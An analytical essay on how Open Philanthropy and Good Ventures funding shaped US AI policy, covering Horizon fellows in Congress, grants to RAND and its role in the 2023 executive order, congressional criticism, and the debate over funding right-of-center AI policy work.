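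Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI industry. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's company. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing, which only a few companies could afford to comply with. If she was right, a fellow who came to Blumenthal's office from OpenAI could have helped write a rule that protected OpenAI from competition.

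Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied that money was the motive. He said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones that build less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June.

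These replies weaken the charge of profiteering, but Stretton's objection also covered policy interests, which Open Philanthropy openly had. Open Philanthropy wrote in its call for the pilot that US policy would shape the technologies it cared about. Zwetsloot's defence was more relevant to this point. He said the programme did not pursue particular policies and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

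Stretton's rule would be hard to apply without ending most such fellowships, because the donors most willing to pay for AI expertise usually care about AI policy. Zwetsloot agreed that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Until Congress pays for such staff, an office that turns down a fellow may have no specialist at all. This is a good reason for offices to accept fellows, but doing so leaves them dependent on which subjects private donors choose to fund.

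David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts, and called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

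Levine replied that Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". That is hard to reconcile with the original advert, in which Open Philanthropy invited applications in its own name, promised introductions to hiring managers and kept a say in renewals. Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently while Open Philanthropy incubated it, so his team may have done the work under Open Philanthropy's name.

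The record on disclosure is mixed. Good Ventures published the name and host of every fellow in the pilot. But Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since then, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Much of that share remains unclear because the later tax filings show donor-advised funds. Skaggs's remedy would be less disruptive than Stretton's, because an office could publish who pays a fellow and still keep the fellow.

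### Whether offices turned fellows away

No public record appears to show an office dropping or refusing a Horizon fellow because of the link to effective altruism. The available figures suggest that the programme grew after the Politico investigation. Founders Pledge's count of more than 50 fellows dates from after the investigation, and roughly half of all placements up to early 2026 came after that count. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service, well over 1,000 people applied in the latest fellowship round, and total applications to its programmes had more than tripled in a year.

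Some Republican offices also remained willing to host fellows. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who entered the Senate in January 2025, hosted one there more than a year after the investigation. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, has also taken a fellow. However, the Washington Examiner's count of nine Republican placements is a running total, so it would not fall even if several of those offices had decided never to host again.

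The Washington Examiner presented these placements as suspicious. It pointed out that many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that two fellows had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government. Banks had introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

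A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments and against overly burdensome AI regulation. Horizon said it takes no policy positions and that host organisations decide what fellows do. The article repeated Stretton's 2023 criticism but did not report that any office had ended a placement. It is also hard to tell what the fellow changed in this case, because many Republicans with no connection to effective altruism want to keep advanced chips from China.

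In mid-2026 Horizon expanded its work with the Trump administration's agencies. The White House had just issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security, and many of the offices responsible needed specialists. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in federal offices as soon as possible. It also mentioned a separate fellowship for the Energy Department's programme on AI for science, and a forthcoming interview with Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) lists starting salaries for the rapid fellowship of $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. Horizon evidently expected agencies to accept its fellows, but an advert cannot show how many agencies did.

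Horizon reports that nearly all its fellows find a host, but if one senator rejects a fellow because of the effective altruism label, the fellow can go to another office and still count as a success. Interested offices usually outnumber fellows. According to the pilot's advert, 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019. A programme with that much demand could lose many hosts before its placement rate fell, and those could include the offices that mattered most, such as those of senators who lead on AI.

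A fall in federal placements could reflect staff cuts rather than damage from the effective altruism label. By mid-2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had hosted a fellow in the pilot, had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. Cuts that deep could leave an agency with nobody to supervise a fellow, no matter who paid the salary.

The senior officials' attacks on effective altruism that Forlini describes came in September 2026, after applications for the 2027 fellowship closed on 30 August. The 2027 fellows will start approaching offices in April 2027, and their results will be the first from a full cohort to show whether the attacks have made hosts more reluctant to take fellows.

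## Grants to RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

RAND has advised the American government on security since the 1940s and runs four government-funded research centres, so it did not need effective altruist money to be heard in Washington. In 2022 it appointed Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, as its chief executive. The next year Open Philanthropy began giving RAND large sums to spend at Matheny's discretion. By the end of 2023 RAND staff had helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI, and members of Congress from both parties were questioning the quality of research like RAND's.

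### What the gifts paid for

The first gift, of $5.5 million, came in April 2023. Open Philanthropy said that Matheny's earlier work in government and at CSET had impressed its staff. He used the money to start a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers could use.

The second gift was for biosecurity, including research on pandemic preparedness and training for new specialists. Bordelon put it at $10 million in May 2023, but Open Philanthropy's record gives $14 million. Open Philanthropy may have added the difference later. A third gift followed in October, the month of the executive order. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), this gift also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China.

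| Date | Amount | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme, research fund |
| May 2023 | $10 million or $14 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme, research fund, graduate school, China centre |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme, research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| Later in 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
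| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme, research fund, graduate school, China centre |

The later grants mostly continued the same work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* both list the training programme and the research fund. Open Philanthropy let Matheny divide the $5 million among several projects, and its $6 million went to the centre that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had directed.

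The six gifts for AI and other new technologies total $32 million. Gifts for biosecurity bring the total to $42 million or $46 million. RAND is large enough to take this money without depending on it. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* reports that RAND has nearly 2,000 employees and revenue of over $350 million a year. Even if RAND spent the whole $46 million in two years, the gifts would have supplied less than 7 per cent of its income over that period. Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80 per cent of the gifts to CSET.

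The money mattered far more to RAND's work on AI. Government clients usually decide what RAND studies for them, whereas a gift at the chief executive's discretion lets staff choose a subject before any agency asks about it. RAND has since built the Center on AI, Security, and Technology on the work of two earlier centres, one for technology policy and one for biosecurity. RAND describes much of the new centre's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors". Its staff study how to protect advanced models from theft, how much computing power frontier AI needs and how AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The grant records do not include staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how many of these researchers RAND would have employed without the money.

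Other donors eventually paid for some of this work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, which leaves about $21 million for the rest of the project. The Audacious Project pools money from many donors, so by late 2024 RAND could raise large sums for AI without relying on Open Philanthropy alone. By then, 18 months after the first gift, RAND had a record in the field to show donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, gave RAND's technology centre another $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

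### Alstott's licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023, the month of the first gift, Alstott emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. He wanted Congress to pass requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of the most powerful models. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and that recipients should "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

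Bordelon obtained the email. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, confirmed its contents and said that Alstott had asked for privacy because the document was not yet final. Hiday added that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect RAND's recommendations, and that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

An author has good reason not to publish an unfinished draft, but less reason to keep it secret after sending it to 40 people who help write laws, because it can influence them even if it isn't final. The email therefore gave critics a fair complaint about openness, one that would apply to any think tank whose staff circulated a private plan for regulation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described the situation to Bordelon as "all kind of hidden" and said Open Philanthropy's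 network could push Congress towards policies without lawmakers knowing of the conflicts of interest.

Much of the substance soon became public. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, Alstott (2023) said frontier models should undergo an independent assessment, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Under his proposal, the government could hold back an unsafe model until its developer had fixed the problem. This is close to licensing, though Alstott did not use the word. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

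### RAND's part in the executive order

At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny told staff that RAND's work had contributed to new export limits and to "a key executive action" the White House was due to take the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October.

Accounts of RAND's role differ. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited both accounts in a September 2024 letter to Matheny. He went further than Politico, writing that the order "captures all six" of the proposals in Alstott's Senate testimony.

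The texts make it possible to check that claim.

| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who train powerful models | Made owners report large clusters, and began rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers protect frontier models from theft | Made developers report how they protect their models |
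| Independent assessors test frontier models, and unsafe models can be held back | Made developers report the results of their own safety tests |
| Companies can share safety problems without legal risk | No general equivalent |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it check their customers | Set up a screening framework that included customer checks |
| Suppliers screen orders of DNA above a minimum length for dangerous sequences | Made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow the framework |

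Five of the six proposals have a weaker counterpart in the order. The order mostly required companies to give the government information, while Alstott wanted the government to be able to stop them. A licensing system would probably have needed a new law.

The closest match between Alstott's proposals and the order is the figure of 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that computers perform during training. Alstott suggested that the rules for frontier models apply to any model trained with more than that, which he described as several times more than any existing system had used. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, had given the House Science Committee the same figure in June as an example of when companies should have to report a training run. The order used it as its main threshold for reporting. This match supports the reports that RAND helped with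 the drafting, though RAND and the White House could also have taken the figure from the same outside experts. RAND's influence was confined to part of a broad document. AGORA's summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* also covers privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI, none of which appears in Alstott's six proposals.

This influence is harder to credit to the gifts. Matheny testified two months after the first gift, which left little time for new research to shape his advice. He and Alstott had recently worked on technology and security in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny also recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help the administration with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the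 government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

RAND's access in 2023 therefore depended on relationships that predated the gifts to RAND. Some of those relationships came from CSET, so Open Philanthropy's earlier funding of CSET may have contributed more to the order than its gifts to RAND. The RAND gifts probably helped by paying for staff time to turn a general idea into detailed text.

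People in Washington were also working on these risks independently of the movement. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon whose company had taken no philanthropic money, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Without RAND, the White House would probably still have issued an order on AI, but its reporting rules might have been vaguer or used a different threshold.

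### The House Science Committee's letter

The order led the Commerce Department to set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had little money and needed outside researchers. The leaders of the House Science Committee soon complained about its choice of partners.

*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, names the six people who signed the letter of 14 December. They were the Republicans Frank Lucas (the committee's chairman), Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte, and the Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee. All six led the committee or one of its subcommittees.

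House lawmakers objected to how NIST was awarding the money. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that on 2 November NIST officials told committee staff they meant to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The officials did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes their letter as a request for details on how NIST would fund and oversee the work.

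The lawmakers also wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", "fail to provide evidence of their claims" and disagree about basic definitions. The letter did not name the two groups that NIST had chosen, but two anonymous sources with knowledge of the plan identified RAND as one. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

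RAND rejected that criticism. Its spokesperson Erin Dick said the report had passed RAND's usual checks, which include peer review, according to an updated copy of *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). Both sides could be right, because a review arranged by the think tank itself is not the same check as review by an academic journal. The lawmakers' wider point about evidence had some force. Alstott had told the Senate that existing AI models could help people cause pandemics through biological attacks, but his written testimony cited no experiment to support this.

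The evidence that the label played a part comes from the same two unnamed people, who said lawmakers and committee staff were worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy and the think tank's growing attention to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). One of them said the committee cared about the science of measurement and that researchers on existential risk had no benchmarks. By their account, then, the concern was about research methods as well as the donor.

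The committee's other actions suggest that the label was a minor factor. It had a Horizon fellow on staff that autumn. In February 2024 three of the six signers, Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren, asked for another $10 million for the AI Safety Institute (Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They evidently wanted the government to study AI safety and wanted NIST to choose its partners openly. An award made without competition to a think tank with a different donor would probably have drawn much the same letter, though perhaps less interest from journalists.

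It is unclear whether RAND ever received the award. NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not made a decision. If RAND lost the money, NIST's decision to skip a competition is a more likely cause than effective altruism.

### Suspicion in the Senate and inside RAND

Cruz's letter came nine months later and was more hostile and partisan. He accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor social media and of writing an order that would protect large AI companies. He demanded a full account of RAND's role and the names of everyone who worked on the order.

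Parts of his case were wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but VentureBeat had reported in January that Matheny left it at the end of 2023. Matheny did have a conflict of interest, though, because he had joined the trust in September 2023, while RAND was advising on rules that would apply to Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the position and that he had no financial interest in the company.

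Cruz mentioned effective altruism only in passing, to describe Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director who also worked part-time for RAND. His main complaints were about Biden, censorship and corporate power, and he could have made them even if RAND's donor had been an ordinary technology investor. He made more use of the gifts themselves, citing $16 million for AI work, the sum of the April and October 2023 gifts.

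The association also caused friction among RAND's staff. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* mentions accusations within RAND that its leaders were pushing an effective altruist agenda. Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, publicly called the movement's debates a distraction from AI policy. But he also told VentureBeat that RAND's mix of disciplines and opinions would prevent anyone from imposing an ideology. Since he could criticise the chief executive's movement in the press, he does not seem to have been under much pressure to agree with it.

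The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, also received several grants from Open Philanthropy to study the dangers of advanced AI, but it attracted much less attention. One grant, in 2020, supported Paul Scharre's work. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI, as Alstott did. Another provided $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on military uses of AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. CNAS told Bordelon that it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources. Bordelon listed it as part of the same network, but the House letter and Cruz's letter were about RAND's work. CNAS's grants paid for particular projects, and it had no comparable reported role in the executive order. The contrast suggests that RAND's closeness to the White House drew more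 suspicion than the donor's name did.

### What survived the order

In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider more lasting laws. Congress did not turn the reporting rules into law, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report regularly on their models and computing clusters, but had not finalized it.

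The provisions on synthetic DNA did better. In May 2025 Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework, so screening remained a policy goal. Biosecurity had supporters in both parties, and their support did not depend on their view of AI companies. The administration also kept the AI Safety Institute at NIST, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

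In 2026 the Trump administration revived the idea that the government should examine powerful models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this as a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. Under a 2 June order, developers can voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before they give other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Alstott had asked for mandatory assessments and the power to hold a model back.

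This is weak evidence of lasting influence for RAND. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that the 30 days are meant to let officials find cybersecurity threats, while Alstott had concentrated on biological weapons. By 2026 officials could see for themselves what the models could do. RAND may have made the idea familiar, but the administration had rejected it when it rested mainly on expert advice and adopted it after the threat became more concrete. Outside experts still had a role after the order came out. In notes on the text by CNAS staff (2026), Daniel Remler asked why CAISI was not at least helping to lead the work, "given its experience and capacity".

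RAND also kept its largest client, the Pentagon. In 2026 its defence research institute won a Pentagon task order worth $452.5 million, under a contract that could reach $985.6 million, according to GovConWire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis*. That order is about 14 times the total of Open Philanthropy's gifts for AI and other new technologies, but it pays for defence studies and war games, which the Pentagon has bought from RAND for decades. RAND's AI centre still relies heavily on donors, so a dispute over effective altruism could hurt the centre without much harming RAND as a whole.

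## The shortage of funding for conservative AI policy work

In January 2025 Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress. Some already distrusted groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, as Cruz's letter to RAND shows. But a think tank can also lack access because its staff don't know anyone in the office they want to reach. If Open Philanthropy's funding choices left its grantees with few Republican contacts, those choices caused some of the harm that seems to come from the effective altruism label, and that harm would have occurred without the label.

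### Habryka's accusation

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. In 2024 he wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and didn't want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing.

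Habryka was most worried about groups that already had grants. If they believed they could lose their funding by working with conservatives, they would avoid them, and AI policy would become a Democratic cause. This fear could be strong because so much of the money came from one source. Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* in December 2024 that groups eligible for Good Ventures money often got 80 per cent of their funding from it.

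Suppose a group has a budget of $1 million, of which Good Ventures supplies $800,000. Another donor offers $150,000 for a project with conservative offices. If the director sees a one in five chance that the project will cost the group its main grant, the expected loss is

0.2 × $800,000 = $160,000,

which is more than the project would bring in. The director says no, and Good Ventures never has to refuse anything.

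Habryka said that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had told him of its reluctance. He also had a grievance, since Lightcone had lost its Good Ventures funding. His claim was hard to settle from outside. In the online discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the leader of another organisation replied only "This is false". Someone else offered a Norwegian think tank as a counterexample, which Habryka dismissed because he had meant American politics. He then gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and concluded that there was no public counterexample. The test was weak, as he partly admitted, because he had used the first wording that came to mind and the list covered less than a year under the new limits.

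Another participant found better counterexamples. Open Philanthropy made three grants for immigration work to the Niskanen Center, which grew out of the libertarian right. In 2021 it also funded a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference. This participant thought the funder objected to racist views among some people around LessWrong, not to conservatives in general. But none of these grants was for AI, and Habryka dated the change in Good Ventures' attitude to 2023 or early 2024.

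The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank that works on technology, is a closer test. Open Philanthropy gave it $552,500 in June 2023 for research and advocacy to improve AI safety, according to the grant page *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy*. This refutes the claim that the funder had never supported such work. But *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* records a final grant of $423,500. Together the grants total $976,000, less than 1 per cent of what CSET received. Todd, who had advised on another fund's grants that year, said Good Ventures had recently stopped funding "many Republican-leaning think tanks", and gave FAI as his example.

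Habryka suggested a milder claim that he thought an informed critic could accept: Open Philanthropy had become "much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organizations", but his original wording was too strong. The grants to FAI fit that version well.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, answered late in 2024 that reducing catastrophic risk from AI through policy was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But most people in the field were personally left of center and had better contacts on that side. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several donors.

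After a reader asked whether the absence of Good Ventures from his list of donors meant anything, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team some time ago that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said that the boundary was fuzzy, might move, and was far from the ban Habryka had described. He also thought that it should make little difference to anyone planning a project, because the shortage was of good proposals. His team had been looking for right-of-center proposals for years and had found only a few that seemed good enough, while other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions.

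Muehlhauser added that Good Ventures did pay for plenty of work that engaged with the right. He cited the Horizon fellows, some of whom served in Republican offices, and expected more such work now that Republicans were about to control the government.

This reply answers Habryka's fear about existing grantees better than his complaint about new ones. A nonpartisan group that briefs Republican staff differs from a conservative group whose staff worked for Republicans, share their aims and get their calls returned. Good Ventures funded the first kind and turned away some of the second. Habryka's argument about incentives depends on nonpartisan groups fearing punishment for talking to Republicans, but he named no group that had lost a grant for doing so when he made it. Groups may still have been afraid, because Good Ventures had not published its limits and a cautious director would have had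 to guess at them.

Moskovitz gave some idea of his reasons in a public exchange in 2024, when Good Ventures was leaving several other areas that had made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving. He objected to people who attributed the exits to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were scarcer than money, and that he worried about retribution for his national political work. He was not discussing conservative think tanks, but his remarks help explain why a prominent Democratic donor might not want to answer for a conservative group's advocacy as well.

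### Whether good proposals were scarce

Habryka did not believe the bottleneck was a shortage of proposals. He said that Muehlhauser's team had not met most of the people who could do good work on the right, and that this followed from earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Conservatives won't apply to a funder they think is hostile, and a grantmaker whose friends are mostly on the left won't hear about their projects. Habryka knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had raised money with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he thought its involvement had been slightly unhelpful overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not considered those projects great opportunities. He asked Habryka to send promising people to the team's open call for proposals.

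That route has since closed. Coefficient Giving moved staff time towards looking for gaps in the field, though it expects to hold other calls. Strangers can apply to an open call, but when staff look for projects themselves, it matters more whom they already know. The change therefore strengthens Habryka's point about networks.

Some evidence also indicates that money was tighter than Muehlhauser suggested. He acknowledged that the other donors declined most of his team's recommendations, though he said the recommended groups often got funded in the end. Todd estimated that organisations in the categories Good Ventures had dropped could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He thought they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than Good Ventures' in a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. If Good Ventures required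 10 units of expected benefit for each $1,000, a nonpartisan group could get a grant for a project offering 12, while a conservative think tank would have needed to offer 15 to 30.

Todd's figures cover every category that Good Ventures had dropped, including the LessWrong community and research on digital sentience, so the bar for conservative groups alone may have been different. His details still suggest unmet demand. The fund had planned to give out between $5 million and $15 million. It gave more than $19 million, and he said this was not enough to fill all the gaps. He named an AI fellowship at FAI among the projects that could use more money. Tallinn had backed FAI before. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute* lists a grant of $189,000 in July 2023, about a third of what Open Philanthropy had just given.

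Conservative institutions soon found their own money. In November 2025 the America First Policy Institute (2025), a think tank aligned with Trump, announced a $10 million, three-year programme on AI and called it the conservative movement's most significant investment in the subject. If that is true, the conservative AI policy field had been very small. The programme costs about $3.3 million a year, less than a third of what CSET's founding grant provided each year.

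A larger effort followed in March 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that a coalition including the Heritage Foundation planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising. The coalition, called the Alliance for a Better Future, wants laws against explicit material and against chatbots that groom children or coach suicide, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-Family Coalition Launches to Shield Children from AI Dangers*.

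So there were conservatives ready to work on how AI affects workers, children and American leadership, and donors ready to pay them. Proposals were scarce by Muehlhauser's standard, which counted only those that looked valuable for reducing catastrophic risk. Most of this work would probably have failed that test. But a funder that wanted Republican contacts could have supported conservatives on the AI questions they already cared about and introduced questions about catastrophic risk later. Open Philanthropy had done something similar with CSET, whose reports are mostly about China, chips and workers.

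Other large foundations did not share Good Ventures' caution about conservative groups. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records $1.7 million to FAI in 2025 for a project on reforming the federal government. That grant is larger than both of Open Philanthropy's AI grants to FAI. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists general support for FAI and money for its podcast on political realignment. Neither foundation was paying for AI policy work, but their grants show that a donor outside the conservative movement could fund such a group if it wanted to.

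### What changed in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", which it would judge case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, because it was working with more donors by then and expected to find money for the best projects either way. The announcement supports the milder version of Habryka's claim because it implies that Good Ventures had previously limited which recommendations it would consider in this area.

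No grant to an American conservative group for AI policy seems to have become public since the change. Coefficient's published AI policy grants of more than $1 million for 2025 include ones to the Center for a New American Security, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Global Shield, none of which is a conservative organisation. But the lack of a public grant is weak evidence that none was made. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, puts Coefficient's published grants for AI safety in 2025 at $400 million across 226 grants, and notes that it also makes unpublished grants, which a conservative group might well prefer.

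The clearest public sign of change came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over American AI policy grants from Muehlhauser. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that Coefficient had supported early on. Before that he worked at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favour free markets, and at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats. Coefficient praised his knowledge of the policy landscape and his eye for talent, and did not mention Republicans. His career does give the programme contacts on the free-market right, where Habryka had complained it was weak, but many of the conservatives who want tougher AI rules belong to a different part of the right.

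### How much the gap mattered in 2025

Nobody in this dispute properly counted the political affiliations of people in the field. Muehlhauser's "most" covers people working on AI governance and policy, whether or not his team funded them, and he gave no percentage. The Washington Examiner's tally of Horizon fellows covers only placements in Congress and records the host's party, not the fellow's. One critic of Open Philanthropy suggested a rough way to check any group that calls itself bipartisan, by asking how many of its staff are Republicans. He thought an almost entirely Democratic staff could occasionally do bipartisan work, but often had few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding of Republican positions.

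Better contacts with Republicans would probably not have saved Biden's executive order. Some people in the movement go further and argue that it was right to concentrate on Democrats before the 2024 election, because the industry could always outspend safety groups to get Trump's attention. They treat the Republican Party as one audience, but events in 2025 show that it was not.

About 1,200 people, including many administration staff, registered for the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, according to *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, an account by one of the speakers. Nearly everyone who spoke about technology was deeply suspicious of the industry. Michael Toscano, who directs the Family First Technology Initiative, attacked the idea that Americans must sacrifice their children's happiness to beat China. The speakers' objections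 to AI included job losses, addictive products, threats to religion and the power of Silicon Valley, but few concerned a loss of control over advanced systems. Still, the audience was close to the administration and already wanted to restrain AI companies. A think tank with conservative staff and a good grasp of frontier AI could have given that audience detailed proposals.

Others did more conservative AI policy work than Open Philanthropy's grantees. In January 2026, a year into Trump's term, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and MAGA commentators. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes the resulting declaration, which has five guidelines.

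Election money came next. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a bipartisan nonprofit that had received $20 million from Anthropic and has separate political committees for Republicans and Democrats. In the summer of 2026, the group began a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed AI rules, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The campaign cost about 15 times as much as Open Philanthropy's two grants to FAI.

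Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, found that the network's Democratic candidates won in November and most of its Republicans lost. Because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, these results are weak evidence about whether Republicans were open to the message. Still, late spending bought fewer Republican allies in office than intended.

The funding gap therefore seems to have mattered, though less than Habryka's original claim implies. By 2026 conservatives had their own campaigns for tougher rules, but they lacked a conservative policy institution with the technical depth that CSET had spent years building. Such an institution could have explained model testing or computing thresholds to Republican staff in terms they trusted, but it would have taken several years to build. Good Ventures widened its limits more than eight months after Trump took office, too late to have one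 ready for 2025.

### Missing contacts or hostility to the label

When a group can't get a meeting with a Republican office, outsiders can't tell whether the staff have never heard of it or are put off by what they've heard about its donor. Some comparisons could separate these explanations, because the two would lead to different results.

| Case to observe | If missing contacts are the problem | If the label is the problem |
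|---|---|---|
| A conservative group takes effective altruist money and the press reports it | Offices keep meeting it | Offices stop meeting it |
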